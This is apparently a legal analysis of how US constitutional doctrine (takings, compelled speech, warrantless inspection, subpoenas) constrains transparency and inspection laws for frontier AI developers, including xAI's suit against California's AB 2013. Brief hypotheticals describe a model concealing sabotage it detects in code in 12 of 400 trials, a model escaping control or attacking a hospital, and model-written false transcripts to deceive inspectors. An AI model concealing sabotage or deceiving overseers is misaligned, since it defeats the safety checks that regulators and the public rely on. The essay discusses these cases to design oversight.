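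xAI has a better argument about timing. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024 but applied it to models released up to 32 months earlier, when developers had less reason to expect a disclosure duty. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the takings claim, though xAI would still have to name a secret. It could name one without revealing it to competitors, because courts routinely let companies file trade secrets under seal.

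### The compelled-speech claim

How hard a disclosure law is to defend under the First Amendment depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Few laws pass. The company argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, and that legislators wanted the disclosures to help identify and mitigate bias in AI, which is a politically contested subject. Sokhansanj replies that the statute asks only about the sources and technical characteristics of data and does not require anyone to report on bias.

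Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied the usual test for such speech, intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be a reasonable fit for it. He found that xAI had not shown that it would probably win.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It lets the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as with food labels, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

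Courts have since given more weight to the word "uncontroversial." The research institute LawAI traces the change to *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. The same court is now hearing xAI's appeal.

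### The appeal

The appeal, No. 26-1591, concerns only the refusal of a preliminary injunction. In its opening brief in May, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The company argued in its reply that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

California described the summaries as "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI still had not named a specific secret it would have to publish.

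Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), from a nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups, makes the fullest argument. It compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers do not have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. xAI contends that speech is commercial only if it proposes a sale. The brief answers that courts developed that definition for laws restricting what companies choose to say in advertisements, so it poorly suits reports the law requires them to write.

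Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute also favours a relaxed test. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that users need the information as citizens as well as customers. The Center for Investigative Reporting wants the data for its journalists. It also has another interest, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024 for using its articles without permission, as Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit* acknowledged.

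The three judges who heard the case on 18 November 2026 appeared skeptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court.

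The drug-price decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), is a particular problem for xAI. Oregon makes drug companies report on their prices and may publish a trade secret from those reports if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit rejected speech and takings challenges to that law as written, although a company could still sue if the state published a particular secret. A request to put the decision on hold was pending in July 2026, according to the brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology.

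### What a more detailed law would face

Bernal's ruling offers limited reassurance to a legislature that wants developers to publish safety research. AB 2013 requires general information, and xAI responded in general terms. A developer challenging a law that required it to publish an evaluation method could name the method, show what it cost to devise and explain how a competitor would use it. Its challenge would largely avoid the weakness that defeated xAI's motion.

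The speech claim could also become stronger, because a developer's view of how likely its model is to escape control is a judgement on which experts disagree, whereas the source of a dataset is a fact. In *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies express opinions on contested subjects. A state could answer that it asks developers only to explain how they assess dangers in their own product, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than helping customers compare chatbots. That answer seems good for test results but less certain for predictions.

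Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* suggested that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and struck down the training-data law. A win for xAI on takings or vagueness grounds, it suggested, would probably threaten fewer laws. Sokhansanj names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that xAI's speech theory would call into question.

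### Who may redact what

Unlike AB 2013, those two safety laws let developers black out trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve, since a developer that may withhold a secret can hardly claim that the state took it. The proposed FRONTIER Act has one set of rules for a developer's own publications and yearly compliance audit (section 4) and another for reports by the licensed IVO that only the very largest developers must hire (section 5).

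| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
| Limit on the amount | What is necessary | None beyond the permitted purposes | What is reasonably necessary |
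| Explanation to readers | Character and reason of the redaction, as far as secrecy allows | Character and reason | Character and reason |
| Who has the full text | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer, the IVO and the Under Secretary; the US Attorney General on request |
| Procedure for contesting a redaction | None | None | Review by the Under Secretary within 30 days |

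"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is a wide category. It presumably exists to keep attackers from using a report to defeat a model's safeguards. But readers of a safety report want to know whether the safeguards work, and a developer could use this category to black out much of that information without claiming a trade secret.

Section 4 is also unclear about who sees the full audit report. Under one clause, the developer gives federal officials a redacted copy. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The second clause would probably prevail in practice, but Congress could easily remove the conflict by amending the first.

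The review procedure in section 5 of the U.S. House bill is the most developed of these rules. The Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in may request a review of any redaction that looks too broad. The Under Secretary may then read the full report in private and decide whether the redaction is lawful. Ordinary citizens and researchers have no right to request a review. The bill does not specify what happens after an adverse decision, but a developer that publishes an improperly redacted report risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill also does not guarantee the developer a hearing or let it keep the passage secret while it challenges the decision in court. These omissions are serious because winning later would not make the passage secret again. The Under Secretary could address some of them by regulation, because the bill allows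 rules on redaction procedures under both sections.

New York and Illinois also let developers publish redacted documents. Hattingh found that the 2025 bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan allow redactions on broadly similar grounds, and that none sets out a procedure for challenging them. New York's bill let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the full safety protocol, but lawmakers rewrote the act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

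Illinois relies more on the auditor, who alone sees the unredacted material. Since the auditor checks compliance with the statute, they arguably must check the redactions too. Hattingh doubted that this would work when he examined an earlier Illinois bill with a similar audit. Deciding whether something is a trade secret can take evidence and legal argument, and an auditor chosen by the developer may have neither the expertise nor much desire to dispute the developer's claim.

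### Hattingh's objection and his two remedies

Hattingh accepts that the law should protect developers' valuable secrets, but he objects that the 2025 bills settled every conflict between secrecy and safety in favour of secrecy. A developer could comply fully and still publish a safety framework that no outsider could understand, because the procedures the public most needs to read about are the kind that qualify as trade secrets.

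He also expects companies to overclaim. The definition is broad enough that a company can usually argue that a passage qualifies, and a court tests that argument only if somebody brings a case. Until then the redaction stands, even if the company's real motive was to avoid embarrassment.

In his view, the longer-term risk is that developers who are allowed to redact every trade secret now will have a stronger takings claim when a later legislature requires them to disclose more. A legislature could weaken that claim by stating in the statute that the rules may change.

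His first remedy is a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the passage on another ground, such as national security. Other fields have precedents. Pennsylvania, for example, can require disclosure of information about storage tanks that bears on public health or the environment, even if it is a trade secret.

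The second remedy is a way to contest redactions. The developer would send its redactions, with reasons, to the state attorney general for assessment. Before rejecting a redaction, the attorney general would hear the developer and consider other ways to convey the information. The developer would then publish the corrected version. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea but omits the hearing. The Act has no public-interest exception.

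Hattingh considers the exception more important, because it would shape expectations even if nobody enforced it. He admits that without the second remedy, the exception might change little about what companies redact. That seems right, because the exception would apply at first only if the developer concluded that a secret was indispensable to the public, and a developer inclined to overclaim is unlikely to conclude that.

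### The case for broad redaction

Developers can reply that publishing too much can't be undone, while an official can later order a company to publish a passage it wrongly withheld. A rule that defers to the developer at first therefore avoids the mistake that can't be corrected. xAI's point about partial disclosure supports this argument, since an expert competitor may learn a great deal from a sentence that looks harmless to a government lawyer.

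Publishing a safety test can also spoil it. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the test questions may pass without being any safer. A company that must share every good testing method with its competitors also has less commercial reason to invent one, although it would still need methods that work on its own models.

These are good reasons to keep a method from the public, but much weaker ones for keeping it from a regulator or auditor who must stay silent. They hardly justify hiding a bad result. Leaving a danger out of a report can also be irreversible if people rely on the report and the danger materializes.

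### One secret test under each rule

Hattingh gives the example of an efficient testing procedure that a competitor could copy once it knew the basic premise. Suppose a developer checks for sabotage by asking a model to review code that an earlier copy of the same model has secretly sabotaged. Any rival could build the test within days of reading that sentence. In 400 trials, the model concealed the sabotage 12 times.

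The summaries AB 2013 requires would reveal almost nothing. They cover testing data as well as training data, but the developer could write only that it used synthetic programming tasks.

Under SB 53, the developer could black out the premise, tell readers that it had withheld a proprietary testing method, and keep the original for five years. It should not black out the 12 failures, because a rival could do little with that number. If it did, no official would automatically receive the full text. The attorney general could sue for a violation, but would first have to suspect that the failures existed. New York would be broadly similar, except that the 2025 bill would have let officials ask for the original.

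In Illinois, the auditor would learn the premise and see the failures. If the developer deleted the failures from the published documents, the auditor could treat the deletion as a breach of the statute and record it in the audit report. But the developer also redacts that report before the state receives it, so officials might never see the full finding.

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary the full text. The Under Secretary would see the 12 failures but would have no procedure for ordering the developer to restore them. The US Attorney General could sue, arguing that the deletion served none of the permitted purposes.

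Section 5 would handle the case best if the developer were large enough to need an IVO. Because it allows only redactions that are reasonably necessary, the developer could remove the premise but usually not the number of trials and failures. If the developer removed them anyway, an attorney general could ask for a review. The developer might reply that the failure rate reveals a weakness in its risk-prevention mechanisms, and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an attacker could use it.

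None of these rules would make the developer publish the premise, but Hattingh's exception might. If the test were one of many and an IVO had confirmed that it worked, the public could be reasonably informed without knowing how it worked. If the developer's whole case for releasing the model depended on this test, outside researchers could not judge that case without the premise, and the developer might have to publish it. The developer could then bring the takings claim that xAI could not, over one identified method that every competitor could start using the same week.

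## Inspectors on the premises and the warrant requirement

If a developer consents to an inspection, a government official bound to secrecy can read its secret test without most of the takings problems that publication causes. If the developer refuses, the official usually needs a warrant, except in the few closely regulated industries. Whether frontier AI development could become one of those industries depends on a series of Supreme Court cases about apartments, guns, quarries and hotels.

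### From a San Francisco apartment to a Los Angeles hotel

Until 1967 the Supreme Court did not require a warrant for inspections of this kind, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. It changed course that year in *Camara v. Municipal Court*. A San Francisco housing inspector heard during a routine annual visit that Roland Camara was living in part of a building where the occupancy permit did not allow it. Camara refused several times to let officials in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court held that the city needed a warrant, because without one an occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go or whether the inspector has any authority. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse whose owner had kept out a fire inspector.

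The Court soon made exceptions. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a New York caterer's liquor storeroom after the company's president refused to open it. The Court found that officials had inspected the liquor trade without warrants since before the Fourth Amendment existed, so Congress could authorize such inspections. But Congress had set only a fine for refusing entry, so the agents had no right to break in.

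In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), an agent told a pawnshop operator with a federal gun license that no warrant was needed to see the locked gun room. The agent found two illegal sawed-off rifles there. The Court upheld the search, even though federal gun control was much younger than liquor control. It reasoned that a dealer who accepts a license knows the business will be inspected, and that unannounced visits are essential when the goods are easy to move.

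The government then claimed the same power over almost every workplace in the country. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) arose from a federal safety inspector's visit to an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency had chosen the business through its selection process, without receiving a complaint. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that Congress could not authorize such searches without a warrant or its equivalent. The majority described liquor and guns as unusual trades, supervised so closely for so long that anyone who entered them had to expect it.

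Three years later, the Court allowed inspectors more latitude in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A stone-quarry operator had turned away a federal inspector who was checking whether the company had fixed earlier violations. The mine-safety statute required at least two unannounced inspections a year for surface mines and four for underground mines, and the government had set detailed standards for mines. The Court upheld the statute because operators knew what to expect and inspectors had little choice about whom to visit. Inspectors also could not force their way in. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator could raise any privacy concerns there.

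The operator also pointed out that federal law had covered quarries only since 1966. The Court replied that a long history of regulation often matters but cannot be a requirement, because then new and hazardous industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these considerations into a test. City police had inspected an automobile junkyard under a state law and found stolen vehicles. The inspection clause had been in effect for only three years, but the Court treated car-dismantling as a branch of the older junk trade, which city law had opened to inspection for at least 140 years. It held that junkyards were a closely regulated industry. Even in such an industry, it said, inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

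1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

The third condition requires the law to give owners notice that the search is lawful and what it covers, and to limit the inspectors' discretion. The New York law met this condition by restricting police to business hours and to certain records, vehicles and parts.

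In the most recent of these cases, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court ruled against the city, which required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. Operators who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court held that hotels must have precompliance review, a chance to put the demand to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. It noted that in 45 years it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Hotels need licenses and must meet sanitary standards, but the Court warned that if such general rules made an industry closely regulated, hardly any business would fall outside the exception.

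Google, now a frontier developer, filed a brief in *Patel* arguing that the exception did not apply. Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues thought it did, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*.

### A warrant without suspicion

An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause, which roughly means good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. An administrative warrant can also rest on evidence of a violation, but under *Barlow's* the agency may instead show that it chose the business under a general inspection plan with neutral criteria. The Supreme Court's example was a plan based on how many employees work in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect it. The agency can obtain the warrant *ex parte*, without telling the company, so it can still arrive by surprise.

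That standard requires very little suspicion, and often none. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the Constitution forbids any warrant without probable cause. He would have let inspectors in without a warrant, which at least avoids changing the meaning of "probable cause".

A neutral inspection plan is easy to write if only about a dozen companies count as frontier developers. An agency could inspect all of them once a year, in random order. It would face legal trouble only if it singled out a company for a bad reason, such as its chief executive's public criticism of the president.

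The warrant still gives the company some protection. A judge confirms that a statute authorizes the inspection and that the inspector is following the plan, and the company learns from the warrant what the inspector may look at. In a footnote, the Court added that defining the scope carefully is particularly important when an inspector wants documents. This matters for AI because nearly everything of interest in an AI laboratory is a document or a data file, whereas a factory inspector can see a missing guard rail without reading anything. A warrant for "all research records" would invite a challenge, but one limited to the results and transcripts of sabotage tests on models released in the past year would be much safer.

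Officials also cannot use the lower standard to investigate a crime. Under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), as Justia summarizes it, firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant. Investigators who return later to learn the cause need an administrative warrant, and if they find probable cause to suspect arson, they need a criminal warrant to search for more evidence. By analogy, officials could probably enter a data center without a warrant to stop a model that was attacking a hospital. They would need an administrative warrant to return the following week to study what went wrong, and a criminal warrant if they came to suspect that an employee had set the model loose.

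A federal court in Texas enforced a similar limit in May 2025. It refused to authorize a workplace immigration raid with an administrative warrant, which requires a lesser showing than a criminal warrant, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*.

### Kennels, massage parlors and lobster boats

Lower courts have treated industries beyond the four in *Patel* as closely regulated. Judge Owens (2021), in *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, held for the Ninth Circuit that California's massage industry is closely regulated. The Eighth Circuit has applied the exception to a rancher's dump truck, and the First Circuit upheld a Maine rule that puts GPS trackers on lobster boats. The Cato Institute criticizes the Maine decision in *Thompson v. Wilson* and complains that a "vast number" of industries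 already count as closely regulated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar complaint about a trial court in New York in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, a brief to the Second Circuit.

Other courts have been stricter. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit rejected a requirement that charter fishing boats carry GPS trackers. It thought charter boats were a separate industry from commercial fishing and the risk of overfishing did not make them closely regulated.

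*Johnson v. Smith* shows how a stricter court approaches the question. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at his home in Kansas. State law required him to hold a kennel license, treated the license as consent to unannounced inspections, and charged $200 if nobody was there to admit the inspector within 30 minutes. He and his wife sued, and the trial court dismissed the case, but the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claims in June 2024. Judge Hartz (2024) drew four factors from earlier cases: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated.

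Only the second favored Kansas, which had detailed rules on housing, feeding and cleaning. The state had inspected such kennels for just 33 years, and the court gave that history little weight. Only nine states allowed routine surprise inspections of boarding or training kennels, whereas 38 states had laws like the one in *Burger*. There was also no sign that the kennels were dangerous.

The case returned to Judge Kathryn Vratil, who held a one-day trial. In her ruling of 11 June 2025, available in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), she found that kennels were not closely regulated and that the Kansas scheme would fail the *Burger* test even if they were. The state had not shown that it needed surprise inspections. A kennel owner cannot cure a neglected dog or mend a leaking roof in half an hour, and Kansas officials can get a search warrant in 15 minutes or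 less. They had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never done so.

Vratil also held that Kansas could not make license renewal depend on consent to unconstitutional searches. She permanently barred routine surprise inspections of boarding and training kennels. The state may still inspect with a warrant or genuine consent, after a complaint, or before it first grants a license.

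The appeals courts disagree about how much danger matters. According to Judge Hartz, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it. The Johnsons' lawyers also argued that the exception should not apply to physical intrusions, because it rests on an owner's reduced expectation of privacy and recent Supreme Court cases protect property as well. The Tenth Circuit rejected this, but a petition in the Maine lobster case put a version of the argument to the Supreme Court. Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) supported that petition in April in *Thompson v. Wilson*. A ruling accepting the argument could narrow the exception for every industry.

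### Would frontier AI development qualify?

Little published scholarship applies this doctrine to AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* discusses a different problem, the data that people share with technology companies. Writers who propose inspections tend to focus on making them effective. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, observes that several leading proposals depend on auditors' ability to inspect developers' facilities, and suggests learning from other industries how to make such visits reliable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organizations accept auditors and let an AI system screen all their production and research code. The cases above would apply to an American official who tried to inspect facilities or screen code over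 a company's objection.

The argument for treating frontier developers as closely regulated starts with the premise of the California, New York and Illinois laws that a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe. If that is right, the industry looks more like mining than hotels. *Dewey* also supports the argument, because the Court there was willing to consider the *potential* hazards of a new industry without requiring a record of deaths. The judges in the kennel case asked whether the industry was new when the state began to regulate it, and frontier AI, unlike kennels, is.

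Market pressure is also less likely to replace inspections for AI developers than for kennels. Vratil thought dog owners would police kennels because they care about their dogs. A company that buys access to a chatbot has less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers.

The new laws also add statutory detail. They apply to a small, clearly defined group of companies and require safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. They are quite unlike the mixture of tax, licensing and sanitary rules in *Patel*. Courts also have to define the industry narrowly, and frontier development is a much narrower category than software.

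However, the industry's regulatory history is very short. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the Tenth Circuit gave little weight to 33 years of regulation. Akerman described the industry as having largely operated under voluntary commitments to regulate itself. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) found that federal oversight was growing through existing powers and informal coordination rather than through laws written for AI. It is hard to argue that a developer gave up its privacy by entering a supervised trade if the supervision began after it entered.

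The existing laws are also the wrong kind for this purpose. *Patel* distinguished laws that regulate inns from laws that subject inns to warrantless searches. None of the three state laws authorizes government inspectors to enter a developer's offices, so they give a developer no reason to expect an inspection. Only three states have such laws, although counting states may be a poor test when a dozen companies make up the industry.

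A developer would add that its risks are contested predictions, whereas mines had already killed people when Congress regulated them. It could also repeat the warning in *Patel* and argue that if a new technology and alarming forecasts were enough to remove the warrant requirement, a legislature could just as easily remove it for biotechnology, drones or robotics.

A court deciding today would probably side with the developer. The danger argument is serious, but courts have generally also wanted detailed regulation that makes inspections predictable, and that regulation is mostly missing. That could change within a few years if Congress passes a comprehensive statute.

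### What Congress can do by statute

Congress cannot make an industry closely regulated simply by declaring it so or by authorizing inspections. Otherwise the inspection clause would justify itself, and *Barlow's* would have been decided the other way. In *Patel* the Court said that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that its own ordinance made hotels closely regulated. The Third Circuit has also doubted that the government can lower a company's expectation of privacy just by ordering inspections, particularly if the industry existed long before the law.

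But a statute can supply most of what the courts look for. Congress could set detailed safety standards for frontier models, require a license to train them, make specific findings about the danger, and specify how often officials will visit and what they will examine. The quarries in *Dewey* had been federally regulated for only 15 years, and the Court thought the pervasiveness and regularity of the rules mattered more than their age. So Congress can probably bring a dangerous new industry within the exception by regulating it thoroughly, though a short bill that mainly granted a right of entry would not be enough.

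Findings of need made when the law is passed would be valuable. Kansas lost partly because its own attorney general's office and livestock commissioner had opposed regulating boarding kennels, saying that nobody had shown a need. A developer's lawyers would search the congressional record for similar statements about AI, and they would probably find some because politicians are so divided on the subject.

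A license would help show that developers knew what they were accepting, as it did for the gun dealer in *Biswell*. But it would not make an otherwise unreasonable inspection scheme valid, since Vratil struck down the Kansas consent clause along with the searches. The permit exception in *Cedar Point* would not do so either, because it applies to takings claims, not Fourth Amendment claims.

### Photographs of a chemical plant

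A developer might argue that its research deserves special protection from inspectors because the research is a trade secret. Dow Chemical made a similar argument in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). EPA had already inspected Dow's 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan, with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second inspection, EPA hired a commercial photographer to fly over the plant with a precision mapping camera instead of applying for a warrant.

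Dow argued that the photographs could reveal secret details of its equipment, and that a competitor who took them would break trade-secret law. The Supreme Court ruled against Dow, five to four, holding that EPA had not conducted a search because the open areas between the buildings were visible from public airspace. It said that state law on unfair competition does not define the limits of the Fourth Amendment, and that EPA wanted the photographs to regulate Dow, not to compete with it. The Court added that even trade-secret law would not stop an airline passenger or a mapmaker from photographing the plant. It thought that federal laws against disclosure adequately addressed the concern that EPA might leak the secrets. If the government had used the photographs to compete with Dow, the company might have had a takings claim.

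Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought trade-secret law was good evidence of the privacy society is prepared to respect. That seems a reasonable point about what people expect, but the majority's approach has a practical advantage. If trade-secret status determined what an inspector could see, a judge would first have to rule on whether each file was a trade secret.

The same reasoning can help a developer. An incident log with no value to a competitor may not be a trade secret, but the Fourth Amendment still covers it as a private paper in a private office. The Court accepted that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. It left open whether the government would need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public cannot generally obtain, such as some satellite technology.

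The decision probably lets AI regulators photograph a data center from an ordinary aircraft and count its cooling units to estimate how much computing it can do. This might be useful because, as *Certified Safe* notes, only a few data centers can train frontier models. The decision does not give regulators the right to enter the building or read what is on the servers.

### Three inspection laws and one laboratory

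If Congress created a federal AI safety office, the office might want to see the raw transcripts from a developer's sabotage tests. The developer might refuse to let anyone in, saying that the transcripts would reveal its secret testing method.

Suppose the statute lets officials enter at any time, without notice or a warrant, and examine any record they consider relevant. A developer that refuses must pay $1 million a day. If AI development is not closely regulated, this statute fails under *Barlow's* and *Patel*. It would probably fail even if the industry were closely regulated, because it lets officials decide whom to visit, when, how often and what to read, and so does not adequately substitute for a warrant.

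Congress could fix some of this by allowing two visits a year, during business hours, to examine a fixed list of records. It could also drop the fine and make the office go to court after a refusal, as the mine-safety law did. The government would still have to prove that surprise was necessary. Its best argument is that someone can delete or alter a digital file in seconds, much faster than a kennel owner can repair a roof. A developer could also use its own model to write convincing false transcripts.

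The developer would answer that officials can get a warrant without telling the developer, and that requiring unalterable logs would deal with tampering better than a surprise visit. Courts have wanted evidence on such points. The Third Circuit held that the government did not need warrantless inspections of records kept by producers of sexually explicit films, partly because a third of its inspections had followed advance notice and nobody had reported fabricated records. A new AI office would have no inspection history to cite and would have trouble building one without first trying a less intrusive method.

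**Entry by warrant.** The second statute requires the office to publish an inspection plan covering every frontier developer and to apply to a federal judge for a warrant if a developer refuses entry. This is very likely constitutional whether or not AI is a closely regulated industry. The office can get the warrant without evidence that the developer has broken a rule.

The dispute would be about the scope of the warrant, which should name the models, tests and period the inspector may examine, and probably limit copying too. A judge may find it hard to tell whether a request for "all related experiment logs" covers ten files or most of the company's research. Software that searched the archive and showed the inspector only the relevant passages might help, similar to what *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests, but running it would arguably be a search itself. A careless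 inspector could reveal a secret even if the warrant was perfectly drafted, so the developer would also want strong confidentiality rules.

**Scheduled entry with prior review.** Under the third statute, the office gives 30 days' notice and lists what it wants to see. The developer can object to a neutral decision-maker and owes no penalty until the decision-maker rules. Of the three statutes, this one protects the developer most, because the developer can argue that ten transcripts would do as well as 400 before anyone reads them.

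*Patel* supports the arrangement, but it concerned a demand for records. *Barlow's* requires a warrant or its equivalent for entry into private offices, and the Court did not decide whether a court order issued after a hearing was equivalent. A federal judge's order would very probably be enough, but a decision by an official inside the safety office might not be, however fair the hearing. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a judge's order whenever a developer still refuses entry after losing its objection.

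The drawback is that a dishonest developer would have 30 days to hide problems. In *Patel* the Court said that police could seize a hotel register while a challenge was pending if they reasonably suspected tampering, and Congress could likewise require developers to preserve the listed files from the day the notice arrives. That would protect transcripts of tests the developer has already run, but it would not show whether the staff who are supposed to watch the company's agents at three in the morning are normally at their desks. To check that, an inspector would need to arrive unannounced with a warrant.

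## Demands for records, models and continuous data

Officials usually don't have to visit a developer to get its transcripts. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena, a written order to produce documents or testimony, without a judge's approval or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The legal requirements are lower for a subpoena than for an inspection because the company finds and copies the files itself, so no official searches its premises. The company can also dispute the demand before it hands anything over.

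In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), a Labor Department investigator entered the lobby of a motel and restaurant in North Dakota and served a subpoena for payroll records. The company cited *Barlow's* and argued that he needed a warrant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not, because the lobby was open to the public and the subpoena did not authorize him to go beyond it.

### What a subpoena has to satisfy

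In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records that would show whether federal wage law covered them and whether they were breaking it. They objected that nobody had accused them of anything, but the Court held that the department did not need a charge or a complaint. It required that Congress had authorized the investigation for a lawful purpose, that the documents were relevant, and that the list of them was adequate for the inquiry but not excessive.

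*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) allowed an agency to demand documents that did not exist yet. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to write reports showing how they were obeying a court decree. The Supreme Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. It upheld the order because the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was definite enough and the information was reasonably relevant. But it warned that an investigation could exceed the agency's power if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject.

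The FTC still uses this power. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on their AI investments and partnerships.

*Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) quotes a similar standard from *See*, the Seattle warehouse case, where the Court required a demand to be "sufficiently limited in scope, relevant in purpose, and specific in directive" so that compliance would not be unreasonably burdensome.

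### How a company contests one

At the FTC, a company first discusses the subpoena with the agency's staff, who may agree to fewer files or a later date. It can then petition the commission to limit or quash the subpoena, normally within 20 days. The petition is made public except for its confidential passages, and this may deter a developer that wants to keep the investigation quiet.

If the commission rejects the petition and the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. The company can argue that the agency lacks authority, that the request is vague or irrelevant, that compliance would seriously disrupt its business, or that officials are acting in bad faith. The judge can enforce the subpoena, narrow it or reject it, usually without a trial. Under *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), appeals courts generally defer to that decision. A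 company that disobeys the judge's order can be held in contempt of court.

Some statutes penalize refusal without providing for precompliance review, which is a problem under *Patel*. The Liberty Justice Center (2026) cites two 2025 decisions in which courts found that review elsewhere in the law. In *Spirit AeroSystems v. Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit set aside a ruling against a Texas statute that made businesses show their records to the attorney general, after the Texas Supreme Court explained that a business could seek a protective order under the ordinary rules of civil procedure. In *Hudson Shore v. New York*, the Second Circuit upheld penalties for landlords who withhold rental information, because they could first challenge a demand in state court. An AI statute without a review procedure might survive in the same way, but it would be much simpler for the legislature to include one.

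### Self-incrimination, trade secrets and privilege

A corporate developer cannot refuse a subpoena on the ground that its files would show it broke the law. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right. The employee who keeps the files cannot refuse on his own behalf either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court required a company president to produce company records that might incriminate him, but barred prosecutors from using the fact that he personally produced them as evidence against him.

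Employees can still refuse to give oral testimony that might incriminate them. As AI agents take over experiments, this protection may cover less of the knowledge held in a laboratory, because an agent's transcript is a company record.

Trade-secret status seldom justifies a refusal either. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that trade secrets have no absolute privilege and that courts rarely forbid disclosure altogether. More often, a judge issues a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In a lawsuit between competitors, the order may allow only the lawyers to see a file.

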